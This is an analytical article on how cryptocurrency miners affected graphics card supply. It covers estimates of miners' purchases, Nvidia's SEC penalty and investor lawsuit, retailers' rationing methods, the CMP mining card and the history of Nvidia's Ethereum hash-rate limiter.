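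The article's headline share is nevertheless about 10 per cent, because it also counts laptop GPUs, which make up about half of the market. Some miners used gaming laptops, but most wanted desktop cards, and a gamer who couldn't find one would have cared more about the miners' 19 per cent share of desktop cards.

The estimated number of cards depends heavily on the assumed price. Miners who bought thousands of cards directly from a board maker may have paid much less than the average. At $700 a card, $15 billion would have bought 21 million, or 29 per cent of desktop shipments. Some of the money also went on mining-only cards, which the shipment figures leave out.

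Bitpro's 10 per cent seems to make miners less important than Peddie's 25 per cent does. In numbers of cards and dollars, it is the other way round:

| | Peddie | Bitpro, as converted by Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to March 2021 | October 2020 to March 2022 |
| Buyers | Miners and speculators | Ethereum miners |
| Share of | Mid-range and high-end desktop cards | All separate GPUs, desktop and laptop |
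| Cards per quarter | About 0.7 million | About 2.4 million |
| Spending per quarter | About $0.5 billion | About $2.5 billion |
| Share | 25 per cent | 10 per cent |

The shares can differ without contradiction because they have different denominators and cover different periods. The card counts are harder to reconcile. Miners may have bought more slowly in early 2021 than later in the boom, but the gap is probably too wide for timing alone to explain. Peddie's method would have missed any cards miners bought during the shortage that gamers would otherwise have bought.

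Ethereum's hash rate provides a rough check on both estimates. Kiffer and colleagues' figures imply that the network peaked at about 1,070 million MH/s. An RTX 3060 Ti or 3070 computes about 60 MH/s, so 18 million such cards could have supplied all of it. At that speed, Bitpro's 14.2 million cards would have supplied about four fifths of the peak. That is possible, but custom machines and cards that miners owned before the boom would then have supplied only the remaining fifth. Peddie's 700,000 cards a quarter, over six quarters, would have supplied less than a quarter of the peak. The actual number is probably between the two estimates, though it would be higher if many of the cards were slower.

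The same check rules out some popular guesses. One reader guessed in the comments under the article that 90 per cent of cards had gone to miners. That would be 66 million desktop cards, which even at only 30 MH/s each would have produced nearly twice the network's peak hash rate.

### What Nvidia told investors

The number of cards miners were buying mattered to shareholders because this demand could vanish within weeks. AMD's sales had already suffered after the 2013 boom. In 2017 analysts asked Nvidia on every earnings call how much of its growth came from mining.

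Nvidia had one firm figure, the $150 million in revenue from its mining-only cards in their first quarter of sales. It had launched the cards in May 2017. On 10 August, Huang said that Nvidia served "the large majority" of mining demand with these cards, while small miners still bought gaming cards "here and there". In November he called mining "small but not zero" for Nvidia. Kress told analysts that Nvidia had met some of the demand with gaming cards, but that the amount was difficult to quantify.

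The SEC examined Nvidia's quarterly reports for May to July and August to October 2017. Gaming revenue had grown by 52 per cent from a year earlier in the first period and by 25 per cent in the second. Sales staff, mainly in China, reported that miners were behind much of the extra demand. Nvidia could not track individual purchases, but employees' estimates, based on various assumptions, were high enough to make mining a significant factor in the growth of gaming revenue, and neither report mentioned this.

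Both reports did name mining as a significant source of sales in another part of the business, which included mining-only cards. The SEC found that this made the omission of mining's effect on gaming sales more misleading, because a reader would assume that Nvidia had already accounted for the miners. Nvidia's quarterly and annual reports did not name mining as a significant factor in gaming growth until the annual report of 28 February 2018. In May 2022 Nvidia agreed to pay a $5.5 million penalty, about five hours' worth of its revenue in the year the findings covered, without admitting or denying them.

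The SEC did not have to prove intent, because negligence is enough for the violations it found. It also published none of the staff estimates, so its order establishes that mining was significant but not how large it was.

### The $1.1 billion estimate

The investors who sued Nvidia needed a number, and hired an economics consultancy, Prysm Group, to produce one from public data. The Ninth Circuit described its method step by step:

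1. Prysm took the peak hash rate in each quarter for the three most popular coins that people mined with GPUs, and measured how much it had risen since the previous quarter's peak.
2. It divided the increase by the hash rate of a GTX 1060, Nvidia's cheapest suitable card, and found that miners would have needed at least 16.9 million additional cards.
3. It assigned 69 per cent of these to Nvidia, or about 11.7 million.
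4. It multiplied Nvidia's cards by the GTX 1060's list price less 33 per cent for the retailer's margin, which comes to roughly $150 each.

The result was $1.728 billion in sales to miners between May 2017 and July 2018. Nvidia had reported $602 million from mining-only cards over the same period, so the other $1.126 billion must have come from gaming cards.

Several of these choices lower the estimate. Prysm compared one peak with the next as if no miner had retired a card, so it did not count replacements. Retailers' margins were normally under 10 per cent, and miners who bought faster cards would have paid more per unit of hash rate than buyers of the GTX 1060.

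Other choices could make Prysm's estimate too high. When ether rose, gamers who already owned a card could start mining with it, which added hash rate without a new sale. Some of the hash rate growth in 2018 may have come from custom Ethash machines. The weakest input is the 69 per cent market share, which came from Peddie's firm and described August 2016 to January 2017, before the period in question. If Nvidia's share had been 50 per cent, its sales to miners would have been $1.25 billion and the unreported part about $650 million, a little over half of Prysm's figure. However, Nvidia's China team estimated the company's share of the Chinese mining market at over 70 per cent, which gives Prysm some support.

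Judge Gabriel Sanchez dissented from the appeals court's decision, objecting that Prysm had relied on "generic market research and unreliable or undisclosed assumptions". The Digital Chamber (2024), a cryptocurrency trade group, made a similar complaint in a brief supporting Nvidia. The majority thought the assumptions were disclosed and cautious, and pointed to a second estimate that seemed to match.

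That second estimate came from RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank owned by the Royal Bank of Canada. Some reports wrongly credit it to the Bank of Canada, the country's central bank. In January 2019 RBC's analysts calculated that Nvidia had made $1.95 billion from mining between February 2017 and July 2018, $1.35 billion more than the $602 million it had reported.

RBC's estimate covered 18 months and Prysm's covered 15, so the Ninth Circuit cut RBC's $1.35 billion by a sixth to $1.125 billion, almost exactly Prysm's figure. This assumes that miners spent as much in the extra quarter, February to April 2017, as in an average later one. They almost certainly spent less, because ether only began its steep climb that spring. The cut should therefore be less than a sixth, which leaves RBC's estimate somewhat above Prysm's. The two still agree well, though not to within a tenth of a per cent.

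Prysm's figures also help to interpret the SEC's word "significant". They put sales of gaming cards to miners at $199 million for May to July 2017, or 17 per cent of gaming revenue. That implies gaming revenue of about $1.17 billion, up about $400 million given the 52 per cent rise. Miners would account for about half of that growth. The Ninth Circuit's opinion states at one point that miners accounted for about half of gaming revenue that quarter, which contradicts the 17 per cent it gives elsewhere.

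The investors made a similar comparison but overstated mining's share of Nvidia's growth. They compared two quarters of mining revenue, $648 million, with a single quarter's rise in Nvidia's GPU revenue, $520 million, and concluded that mining explained more than all of the growth. For August to October 2017 alone, Prysm's estimate of mining revenue is $299 million, a little under 60 per cent of the rise.

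### Eight years in court

Mining demand faded during 2018. On 16 August Nvidia told investors that it expected no further revenue from mining, and its shares fell 4.9 per cent. On 15 November it forecast sales 7 per cent lower than a year earlier, because shops and distributors were still working through unsold gaming cards. Huang called this a "crypto hangover". The shares dropped from $202.39 to $144.70 in two trading days, cutting the company's value by about $34 billion.

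Shareholders sued that December. Such cases are hard to start in the US because investors must set out facts that strongly suggest executives misled them knowingly or recklessly before they can demand the company's internal documents. The district court dismissed the suit twice, the second time in March 2021, because the investors had not tied particular sales data to particular statements.

In August 2023 the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to revive the claims against Nvidia and Huang, but not those against Kress or Jeff Fisher, the head of gaming. The majority relied on former employees who described Huang as a micromanager who reviewed sales data in detail. It wrote that a chief executive unaware of the source of over a billion dollars in revenue "is unlikely to exist".

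The judges disagreed about a chart in the China team's presentation. It showed that miners there had bought about 840,000 gaming cards and 486,000 mining-only cards between April and July 2017, but that mining-only cards made up 73 per cent of the total in July alone. Sanchez thought this supported what Huang had said in August. The majority replied that one month was not a trend, and that on Prysm's figures miners worldwide had spent three times as much on gaming cards as on mining-only cards in the following quarter. Huang's remark may have been accurate for July in China but a poor description of the year.

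Nvidia appealed, and in June 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, *NVIDIA Corporation v. E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB* (2024). At arguments on 13 November, Justice Elena Kagan said it was becoming "less and less clear why we took this case", according to BFA, a law firm that had filed a brief in the case. On 11 December the court dismissed the appeal as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have agreed to hear the case. The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's decision in force without endorsing its reasoning or Prysm's estimate.

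Back in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the investors got access to Nvidia's internal estimates. Their expert said these were substantially higher than the average estimate from the outside analysts Nvidia had cited. The highest outside estimates put mining at 12.6 to 25.3 per cent of gaming revenue, depending on the quarter. The court blacked out Nvidia's own figures in the public version of its order, but found that they supported Kress on one point, that mining-only cards had met most of the demand from miners in February to April 2018.

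The judge also rebuked the investors' lawyers for repeatedly quoting Huang as saying that mining-only cards met the "vast … majority" of mining demand, when he had started to say "vast" and corrected it to "large". But in March 2026 the judge allowed the suit to proceed on behalf of everyone who bought Nvidia shares between 10 August 2017 and 15 November 2018.

The two sides filed a proposed settlement of $290 million on 24 November 2026. Nvidia denies wrongdoing and said its insurers would pay most of the money, according to The News International's *Nvidia agrees to pay $290 million to settle 2018 crypto investor lawsuit* (2026). The investors' lawyers are asking for up to $62 million of the settlement. A hearing on preliminary approval is due on 4 February 2027, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit* (2026). If the court approves the deal, the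 case will end without a trial, and no judge or jury will have decided how many cards miners bought.

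## How makers and shops rationed cards

Nvidia and most shops could not tell which buyers were miners, but they still tried to keep some cards for gamers in the booms of 2017–18 and 2020–22. They limited how many cards each customer could buy, chose buyers by lottery, sold cards only in person and offered a separate card for miners. Nvidia made little use of price increases, the simplest way to ration a scarce product.

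### Why Nvidia left list prices alone

In the summer of 2021 the RTX 3080 was reselling for more than twice its list price, which Nvidia had not raised. Nvidia's accounts suggest that it received little of the difference. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* puts its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, at 66.8 per cent for the year to January 2022, up from 65.6 per cent the year before. If Nvidia had charged 50 per cent more for all its gaming products that year, with costs unchanged, its overall margin would have been about 73 per cent.

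Nvidia probably limited sales to miners mainly because miners leave when coin prices fall and gamers mostly don't. In an April 2021 column carried by TechCentral, Bloomberg's Tae Kim urged the company to favour gamers as "good insurance for the next crash". During the previous boom, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Asks Retailers to Ensure Gamers Get Graphics Cards* (2018) had argued that gamers who gave up on PCs and bought a console might not come back after miners had moved on to specialised chips. Some of the site's readers commented that they had already switched, including one who could have bought a PlayStation 4, an Xbox One and a Switch for the price of a single GTX 1080.

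Gamers also buy other Nvidia products. Game Informer's *Nvidia Pleads With Retailers To Put Gamers First* pointed out that a miner with eight cards in a rig doesn't buy monitors that work with Nvidia's display technology. Rüegg (2018), in *Is it (stills) worth buying graphics cards just for crypto mining?*, gave a less flattering reason for Nvidia to favor gamers. Miners would sell off their cards after a crash, and gamers who bought one cheaply wouldn't need a new one for a while.

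Nvidia also had limited control over what shoppers paid, since board makers and shops can ignore the list price. Supply contracts may have slowed price increases, since a batch of cards usually ships at the price agreed when the shop ordered it. That would fit TechSpot's observation in 2021 that board makers raised prices a little with each delivery. The American online retailer Newegg tells customers that it bases its prices on the manufacturers' latest costs, which are above the list price of Nvidia's own Founders Edition cards. Nvidia's own cards were therefore the most likely to sell at list price, but few shoppers could get one.

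### Bots and queues

When a card resells for far more than its list price, people will spend time and money to get one at list price. How they compete for cards depends on how the shop sells them.

Online shops sell to whoever orders first, so resellers write software, known as bots, to buy for them. Nvidia's own shop opened sales of the RTX 3080 on 17 September 2020 and received more than ten times the traffic of its previous launch. In *GeForce RTX 3080 Launch* (2020), Nvidia acknowledged that bots and resellers had overrun the site. The company cancelled hundreds of orders by hand and added a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software. Ether had not yet begun its steepest rise, so bots were worthwhile even without a mining boom, as long as a card could be resold for more than its price.

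Selling cards only in physical shops favored the buyers willing to wait longest. Best Buy, an American electronics chain, sold the RTX 3080 Ti only in its stores when the card launched in June 2021 at $1,199. Digital Trends' *People waited overnight at Best Buy for the RTX 3080 Ti* described a store in Los Angeles that had 64 cards and more than 200 people outside, some of whom had waited for over 24 hours. The card resold that month for about $2,180 on average, roughly $980 above its launch price, so a reseller who queued for 24 hours earned about $41 an hour. Some people offered as much as $2,500 for a place in the line, but that probably included the card, since it was more than the average resale price.

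Time spent queuing also benefits nobody, whereas a reseller's markup at least goes to the reseller. In Los Angeles, more than 130 people waited and went home without a card.

### Limits per customer

Some shops limited purchases before Nvidia asked them to. In 2017 the British retailer Overclockers UK sold gamers certain cards, one per customer, and gave special deals to members of its forum, according to Digital Trends' *Bummed that Bitcoin doubled video card prices?*. It also tried to steer miners towards mining-only cards and large power supplies. The Swiss retailer Digitec began limiting each account to two cards that summer. Customers could still buy two GTX 1080s from each brand, so Digitec tightened the limit to two cards from any one series. Some buyers then used bots to open new accounts and place orders.

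In January 2018 Nvidia asked shops around the world to make sure gamers could get cards. Notebookcheck reported that Nvidia advised a limit of two per person and began selling cards from its own website. Nvidia described the request as a recommendation, and TechPowerUp found the response in Germany lukewarm. Shops there set limits of two to five cards per order, not per household. Some retailers said they occasionally received email orders for more than 100 cards.

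A limit of two cards per customer doesn't hinder a gamer, while a miner who wants a hundred must pose as fifty customers. The limit is a sensible way to favour gamers, but it affects only people who buy from shops, and large mining firms were reportedly ordering directly from Nvidia's partners. Limits per order were even weaker. Game Informer noted that the waiting period between purchases was usually no more than 48 hours, so miners generally waited and bought again.

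The request and the limits had no visible effect on prices. The average price of a GTX 1060 had risen from about $285 in June 2017 to about $460 when Nvidia made its request. Two months later, Huang said supply was still nowhere near demand, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO says "we're not anywhere close" to meeting the demand*. Card prices fell later in 2018, after coin prices fell.

The American chain Micro Center tried to identify gamers by what else they bought. PC Gamer's *Micro Center will sell you a graphics card at MSRP* reports that in early 2018 the chain raised its card prices to match Amazon and Newegg, but offered a discount to customers who also bought a processor, motherboard, memory and power supply. Staff promised a price at or close to list, subject to a manager's approval. Someone building a gaming PC needs all of those parts, but a miner can run five cards from one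 cheap motherboard and would have to resell the parts bought with the other four.

Micro Center's bundle discount excluded gamers who only wanted to replace an old card, and some customers reported that it did not bring prices down to list price. The shop still had a commercial reason to offer it because, as Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center Latest To Offer Bundle Deals To Soften GPU Prices* explained, people who can't afford a graphics card often don't build a PC at all, and so don't buy the other parts.

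### Lotteries and sales in person

In early 2021 Newegg introduced the Newegg Shuffle, a draw for the products in shortest supply. Customers chose the items they wanted during a set period, and Newegg picked at random who could buy. Each customer could win at most one item per draw. Newegg designed the draw to remove bots' speed advantage. A buyer could still try to enter under several names, though Newegg says it has ways to detect this.

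A fair draw gives cards to each group in proportion to its share of the entrants. If nine entrants in ten are gamers, gamers will get about nine cards in ten, which is probably better than they would do against bots. But miners can enter as easily as gamers, and because entry is free, everyone's chance of winning is small. *Your Odds of Winning Newegg Shuffle Are Just 0.01%*, published by Tom's Hardware in April 2021, reported that about 100,000 people usually entered. With one card on offer, each entrant's chance would be 0.001 per cent, not 0.01, but every draw offered many cards. One of the site's editors had entered about 150 draws, choosing everything on offer, and won four times. Three of those wins were for bundles that cost well over $2,000.

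Newegg's prices were also moving towards those of resellers. Many winners had to buy a motherboard or a monitor with the card. TechRadar's *RTX 3070, RX 6700 XT, and RX 6800 XT available on Newegg* reported that an Asus RTX 3070 in one draw cost $744 alone, 49 per cent above the list price of Nvidia's version, and $934 with a motherboard. Both were still below the $1,103 buyers paid for a 3070 on StockX in the summer. But Tom's Hardware found that cards in the April draws often cost more than the same cards on eBay, although one reader had won an RTX 3060 and a monitor for several hundred dollars less than the card alone cost there. When the draw price reaches the resale price, winners save nothing, and the shop and its suppliers collect the markup that a reseller would have taken.

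Best Buy sold cards at list price and required buyers to come in person. At its sales in the summer of 2021, staff handed out tickets to people in line and closed the line when the tickets ran out. Bots can't queue in person, and a reseller needs a separate person for each card, which makes bulk buying slow and expensive. Nvidia (2021) said the 26 August sale had beaten the bots, but it did not say how many buyers were gamers, and miners could have queued too.

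HotHardware's *Best Buy Is Giving Gamers Another Chance To Purchase GeForce RTX 30* (2021) described a leaked stock list for a Best Buy sale of about 17,000 cards, with 100 to 200 in each store. Makers were shipping around 12 million desktop cards a quarter, so the sale covered about one in 700 of a quarter's cards. It helped the people who got a card but was far too small to affect the market price.

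Shops have kept using these methods since Ethereum mining ended. PC Gamer reported that Newegg brought back its draw for Nvidia's RTX 50 series, and Micro Center replaced its queues with a raffle. According to Micro Center's *RTX 5090 & 5080 Launch FAQs*, someone who arrives at 9:29 a.m. now has the same chance as someone who camped overnight. The chain also limits each customer to one card every 30 days and enforces this by checking identity documents. This limit is much harder to get around than a limit per order.

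### Miners turn to laptops

Miners who could not get desktop cards bought other products that contained a suitable GPU. The Block's *Some Ethereum miners are turning to gaming laptops* (2021) found that nearly all of the 30 leading sellers of the RTX 3080 on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, were out of stock that February. Some shops had weaker cards but limited each person to one. Customers of the Chinese mining pool F2Pool were ordering gaming laptops by the hundred.

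F2Pool demonstrated mining on a laptop with an RTX 3060 GPU in a Beijing coffee shop, producing 0.00053 ether in four hours. At the ether price of $1,300 at the time, the laptop would have earned about $4.10 a day. F2Pool estimated that the laptop would pay for itself in nine to ten months, which implies a price of roughly $1,100 to $1,250.

Laptops are poor mining machines because buyers pay for a screen, keyboard and battery that add nothing to the hash rate. The Block also judged their GPUs less than ideal in speed and resale value. But a given hash rate was earning more than at any time since January 2018, and a miner could start using an in-stock laptop the same day. Miners' purchases would have left fewer laptops for students and gamers who weren't competing for desktop cards. The number of laptops that went to miners is unknown. F2Pool's co-founder posted a video of what looked like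 more than 100 on shelves, so some miners used them in bulk, but the practice may not have been common.

### A separate card for miners

Nvidia also tried selling separate cards to miners. The SEC found that in 2017 senior managers wanted to capture demand from miners while protecting the supply of cards for gamers. That year's mining-only cards used the same GPUs as the GTX 1060, 1070 and 1080 but had no display outputs. According to TechPowerUp, they looked almost identical to the gaming cards. In February 2021 Nvidia revived the idea as the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor, or CMP. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* said that removing the display sockets improved airflow, so miners could pack the cards more densely, and that a lower peak voltage and clock speed saved power.

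Economists call this market segmentation. A seller who can keep miners and gamers apart can charge miners more during a boom without charging gamers more. This requires a barrier that stops each group from buying the other's product. Leaving out the display outputs stops gamers from buying mining cards, but miners wanted gaming cards, and nothing about the CMP prevented them from buying those. On the day it announced the CMP, Nvidia therefore also announced the hash-rate limiter, which made a gaming card slower at mining Ethereum.

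Without a limiter on gaming cards, miners had good reason to prefer them, because they could resell them to gamers. CMP cards saved some electricity, but Nvidia would still have had to price them well below gaming cards to attract miners who planned to resell.

Nvidia reported CMP revenue separately from gaming revenue:

| Quarter | CMP revenue | Gaming revenue | CMP as a share of gaming revenue |
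|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2021 | $155 million | $2.8 billion | 6% |
| May to July 2021 | $266 million | $3.1 billion | 9% |
| August to October 2021 | $105 million | $3.2 billion | 3% |
| November 2021 to January 2022 | $24 million | $3.4 billion | 0.7% |

On Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2021) in May, Kress forecast CMP sales of $400 million for May to July and said that Nvidia could supply more if miners wanted them. Actual sales, calculated from the annual totals, were a third lower, so the shortfall probably came from weak demand. By the winter, CMP revenue had fallen 91 per cent from its peak. Ethereum's hash rate was still growing, so miners were adding machines, but few of them were CMPs. As the end of Ethereum mining approached, CMPs became a worse purchase because no gamer would buy them afterwards.

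The 2017 cards seem to have done better than the CMP. They brought in $602 million over 15 months, about 35 per cent of the $1.73 billion that Prysm estimated Nvidia had earned from miners. In the third boom, Bitpro's estimate of miners' spending comes to $10 billion a year, and CMP revenue of $550 million is between 5 and 6 per cent of that. This understates the CMP's share of Nvidia's mining revenue, because Bitpro's total includes AMD cards and the markups of shops and resellers. But even if Nvidia received only a quarter of that money, the CMP's share would still have been only 22 per cent.

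### Extra supply or diverted supply

Nvidia said CMPs did not reduce the number of cards available to gamers, because the chips in them did not meet the specifications for GeForce, its gaming brand. This is plausible for some chips. Factories always produce some faulty GPUs, and a chip whose display circuits don't work, or that can't reach the required speed, may still mine well. If Nvidia would otherwise have thrown such a chip away, selling it to a miner adds a card to the total supply.

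TweakTown doubted the claim, because a mining-only card still needs a GPU, board parts and graphics memory. Memory is the stronger objection, because its price was climbing in 2021. If memory limited production, each CMP used memory chips that could have gone into a gaming card, even if the CMP's GPU was faulty. Nvidia might also have sold some of the faulty GPUs in cheaper gaming cards. Kress's offer to supply more CMPs on request is hard to reconcile with a product made only from rejects, because customers' orders don't change how many GPUs the factory rejects. Nvidia may have had a stockpile, or it may have been willing to use GPUs that could have gone into other cards.

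The effect on gamers also depends on what miners would have bought without the CMP. Suppose Nvidia makes ten CMPs from parts that would otherwise have gone into ten gaming cards. Gamers end up with as many cards as before if miners buy the CMPs instead of ten gaming cards, but with ten fewer if miners buy them on top of the gaming cards they already wanted. Wilson's model suggests an outcome in between. Miners buy any card they expect to be profitable, so the CMPs would not simply replace other purchases, but each one raises the network's hash rate and makes the next gaming card slightly less profitable for mining. Gamers are certain to gain only if Nvidia makes the CMPs from parts that gaming cards could not have used.

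### AMD sells to everyone

AMD, by contrast, ruled out a mining restriction. In March 2021 Nish Neelalojanan, a product manager there, told reporters, "We will not be blocking any workload". PC Gamer's *AMD refuses to limit cryptocurrency mining* noted that AMD might have struggled to enforce a restriction, because the code of its Linux drivers is public.

AMD's new cards were less attractive to miners anyway. They had a large store of fast memory on the GPU but a narrower connection to the card's main memory. Games reuse much of their data, so the on-chip memory lets them read main memory less often. Ethereum's puzzle reuses almost none, so the on-chip memory helped little and the narrow connection slowed mining. AMD's best cards reached 58 to 64 MH/s, against up to 120 for Nvidia's RTX 3090. AMD's design for games therefore worked a little like a mining restriction, without software to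 detect miners.

Peddie expected Nvidia's stance to please gamers more than AMD's policy of treating miners as customers too. During the shortage, neither approach cost its maker much. A company that can sell every card it makes at the same price earns the same whoever buys them, so Nvidia gave up little revenue by favouring gamers. Its adjusted gross margin even rose by 0.7 percentage points in the first quarter of CMP sales, which Kress attributed largely to the mix of data-centre products and the addition of the CMP.

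### Did more cards reach gamers?

Gamers who bought a card at list price in a Best Buy store, with a Micro Center discount or through an early Newegg draw paid less than a reseller would have charged. But a gamer who got a card because of a limit or a draw may have taken the place of another gamer. Showing that rationing helped gamers as a group would require knowing how many buyers were miners before and after a rule took effect, and neither Nvidia nor the shops had those figures.

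Prices offer only a weak comparison between the two companies. AMD's RX 6700 XT sold on Amazon in the United States for an average of 2.1 times its list price over the year from April 2021. The four Nvidia cards in Wilson's study sold on StockX for between 1.5 and 2.6 times their list prices in summer 2021. If Nvidia's measures had helped gamers a lot, its cards should have sold for clearly closer to list price than AMD's. The comparison can't rule out a small effect, because the cards differed in how well they mined and the two marketplaces work differently.

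Nvidia's revenue gives a rough upper limit on the value of the gaming cards that the CMP could have freed for gamers. If miners would otherwise have spent all their CMP money on gaming cards, and no CMP used a part that a gaming card needed, gamers would have gained cards worth $550 million, or 4.4 per cent of Nvidia's gaming revenue for the year. The true gain was probably smaller, since some miners would have bought CMPs in addition to gaming cards. In February 2022, a year after it launched the CMP and the limiter, Nvidia still told investors that it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs.

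## The hash-rate limiter: a chip told not to do one task

Nvidia could not identify miners when they bought a card, so in February 2021 it announced that its next gaming card would slow down when mining Ethereum and run at full speed for everything else. It later extended this hash-rate limiter to most of its RTX 30 series, under the name Lite Hash Rate, or LHR. Mining software recovered part of the lost speed within months, and all of it on most models within 15 months of the first card's launch.

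### Half speed for one kind of work

On 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia announced that the card's driver, the software a PC uses to control it, would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50 per cent. The card could otherwise reach 40 to 45 megahashes per second (MH/s). According to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, the limit reduced this to between 20 and 25 MH/s.

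Few other programs read from unpredictable places in memory as constantly as Ethereum mining does. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, thought this made mining easy to distinguish from games and even from other heavy computation, and had not seen the limit take effect in any other use of the RTX 3060. In May 2021 the hardware site Expreview tested a revised version of the card and found that it mined at 21 MH/s and lost no speed in games, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021).

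Halving a card's speed cuts its mining profit by more than half, because the electricity bill hardly changes. Expreview's card drew 119 watts, which costs about 57 cents a day at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. In September 2021, Ethereum mining paid about 12 cents a day per MH/s. If the card draws the same power at full speed, its daily profit is $4.47 at 42 MH/s and $1.95 at 21 MH/s. An RTX 3060 sold for $752 on eBay that August, so halving its speed raises the payback time from 168 days to 386. A miner who expected Ethereum mining to end on schedule in early 2022 had no reason to buy a card that stayed at half speed.

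There were doubts from the first day that the limit would last. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, thought that a limit placed in the driver was very vulnerable, because miners needed to alter only one driver to remove it from every RTX 3060. They compared it to the copy protection on films and games, which has rarely lasted. Nvidia replied the next day that the limit did not depend on the driver alone, and that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (the software stored on the card) would prevent anyone from removing it.

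### The record from launch to removal

| Date | Event | Share of full speed available on limited cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limiter | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a developer driver that lacks part of the limiter | Up to 100% on the RTX 3060, in some configurations |
| May 2021 | Nvidia ships revised RTX 3060s and limited versions of three other models | About 50% on the new cards |
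| August 2021 | Mining software gets round part of the limit | About 70% |
| Early 2022 | Further small gains | 70–75% |
| 7 May 2022 | A mining software company announces a full workaround | 100% on most models |
| Later in May 2022 | Software reaches the last two models | About 90% on those models |
| 15 September 2022 | The Merge ends Ethereum mining | No longer relevant |
| October 2022 | Nvidia removes the limiter | 100% |

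The first report of a breach, in March 2021, was false. News sites said Chinese miners had cracked the limiter, but The Block corrected them in *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter*, citing industry experts who thought cracking it was almost impossible.

Nvidia accidentally caused the first real breach, which it later confirmed. A driver it had published for software developers still contained internal code that lifted the limit on the RTX 3060 in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, estimated that an RTX 3060 at full speed could make about $5 a day in profit. The breach did less damage than it could have because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners mostly use Linux, and because some of the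 limiter's other checks still worked.

In mid-May Nvidia began shipping RTX 3060s with new firmware that did not work with older drivers, including the one Nvidia had released by mistake. At the end of the month it began selling hash-rate-limited versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling promised that the LHR label would appear on boxes and in shop listings, since these models had first gone on sale without a limit. Smith suspected the law required such a label. Nvidia did not limit the RTX 3090 because its $1,500 list price made it a poorer investment for miners.

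Software had raised the limit from 50 to 70 per cent of full speed by August, TechSpot (2021) reported. Kress later told a UBS conference that miners would not unlock the cards completely, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining*. On 7 May 2022 a mining software company announced that it had fully unlocked some cards, The Block (2022) reported. Vortez's *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* reported later that month that the great majority of RTX 30 cards could mine at full speed.

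After the Merge, there was little profitable mining left to restrict. Kiffer and colleagues found that five months later, mining other coins paid about an eighth of what Ethereum had paid for the same work, so an unlimited card earned about a quarter of what a half-speed card had earned before the switch. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported on 13 October that Nvidia's latest driver no longer contained the limiter, though the release notes didn't mention it. It said Nvidia did this to clear its stock of RTX 30 cards. PC Gamer confirmed the change by mining an offshoot of Ethereum on an RTX 3080 Ti (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*).

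Despite the breaches, the limiter probably cut income by somewhat more than a quarter for a miner who bought a limited card in late May 2021 and always ran the best available software. The card would have mined at half speed for about two and a half months, at 70 per cent for nearly nine months, and at full speed for the last four months before the Merge, an average of about 75 per cent. The loss of income was probably larger than the loss of speed because mining paid better in 2021, when the card was slower, than in the summer of 2022.

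### Why the limit was hard to hold

Graphics cards run whatever program their owners load, so a ban on one use is hard to define. Billy Tallis, commenting under Smith and Cutress's article, compared the limiter with Intel's processors that block overclocking (running a chip faster than its rated speed). A chip can measure its own speed, but it has no simple test of what a program is for. Tallis expected Nvidia to end up maintaining something like antivirus software, with constant updates and false alarms. Another commenter replied that a cryptocurrency is far harder to change than a virus, because all its users must adopt a new puzzle together or the coin splits in two.

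The second commenter was right on this point, as Ethereum kept the same puzzle until mining ended. But a limiter that recognises only one puzzle doesn't slow the mining of coins that use others. TechSpot noted in August 2021 that coins such as Ravencoin and Ergo were sometimes more profitable than Ethereum on certain cards. These coins offered miners only a limited alternative, because their networks were small and their difficulty rose quickly when miners arrived. Nvidia could have added more puzzles to its list, but each one would have increased the risk of slowing a legitimate program.

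The limiter also relied on every official driver being correct. Cards used a digital signature to check that a driver came from Nvidia, but the mistaken release carried a genuine signature, so cards accepted it. Until then, Smith pointed out, every RTX 3060 driver had contained the limit, so miners had no older version to fall back on. The mistaken driver had no expiry date, so they could keep using it permanently. Nvidia's new firmware protected only cards it had not yet made.

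Once a card is sold, its owner can decline updates and test ways around the limiter for as long as they like, out of Nvidia's sight. Copying a successful method takes almost no effort, so Nvidia had to block every workaround on every card, while miners needed only one person to find and share one. A large mining firm may be able to pay engineers to look for a workaround, but a hobbyist with two cards can get the same result by downloading a program.

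Miners who got around the limiter also earned more immediately. In September 2021, raising an RTX 3080 from 50 to 70 per cent of its full speed added about $2.35 a day in revenue, or $23,500 a day across 10,000 cards. Owners could tell from their hash rate whether a method worked, and pools paid them for the extra work without asking how they had done it. Nvidia had much less money at stake in defending the limit, since it was selling every card anyway, and any benefit from having fewer used cards on the market after the next crash would come later.

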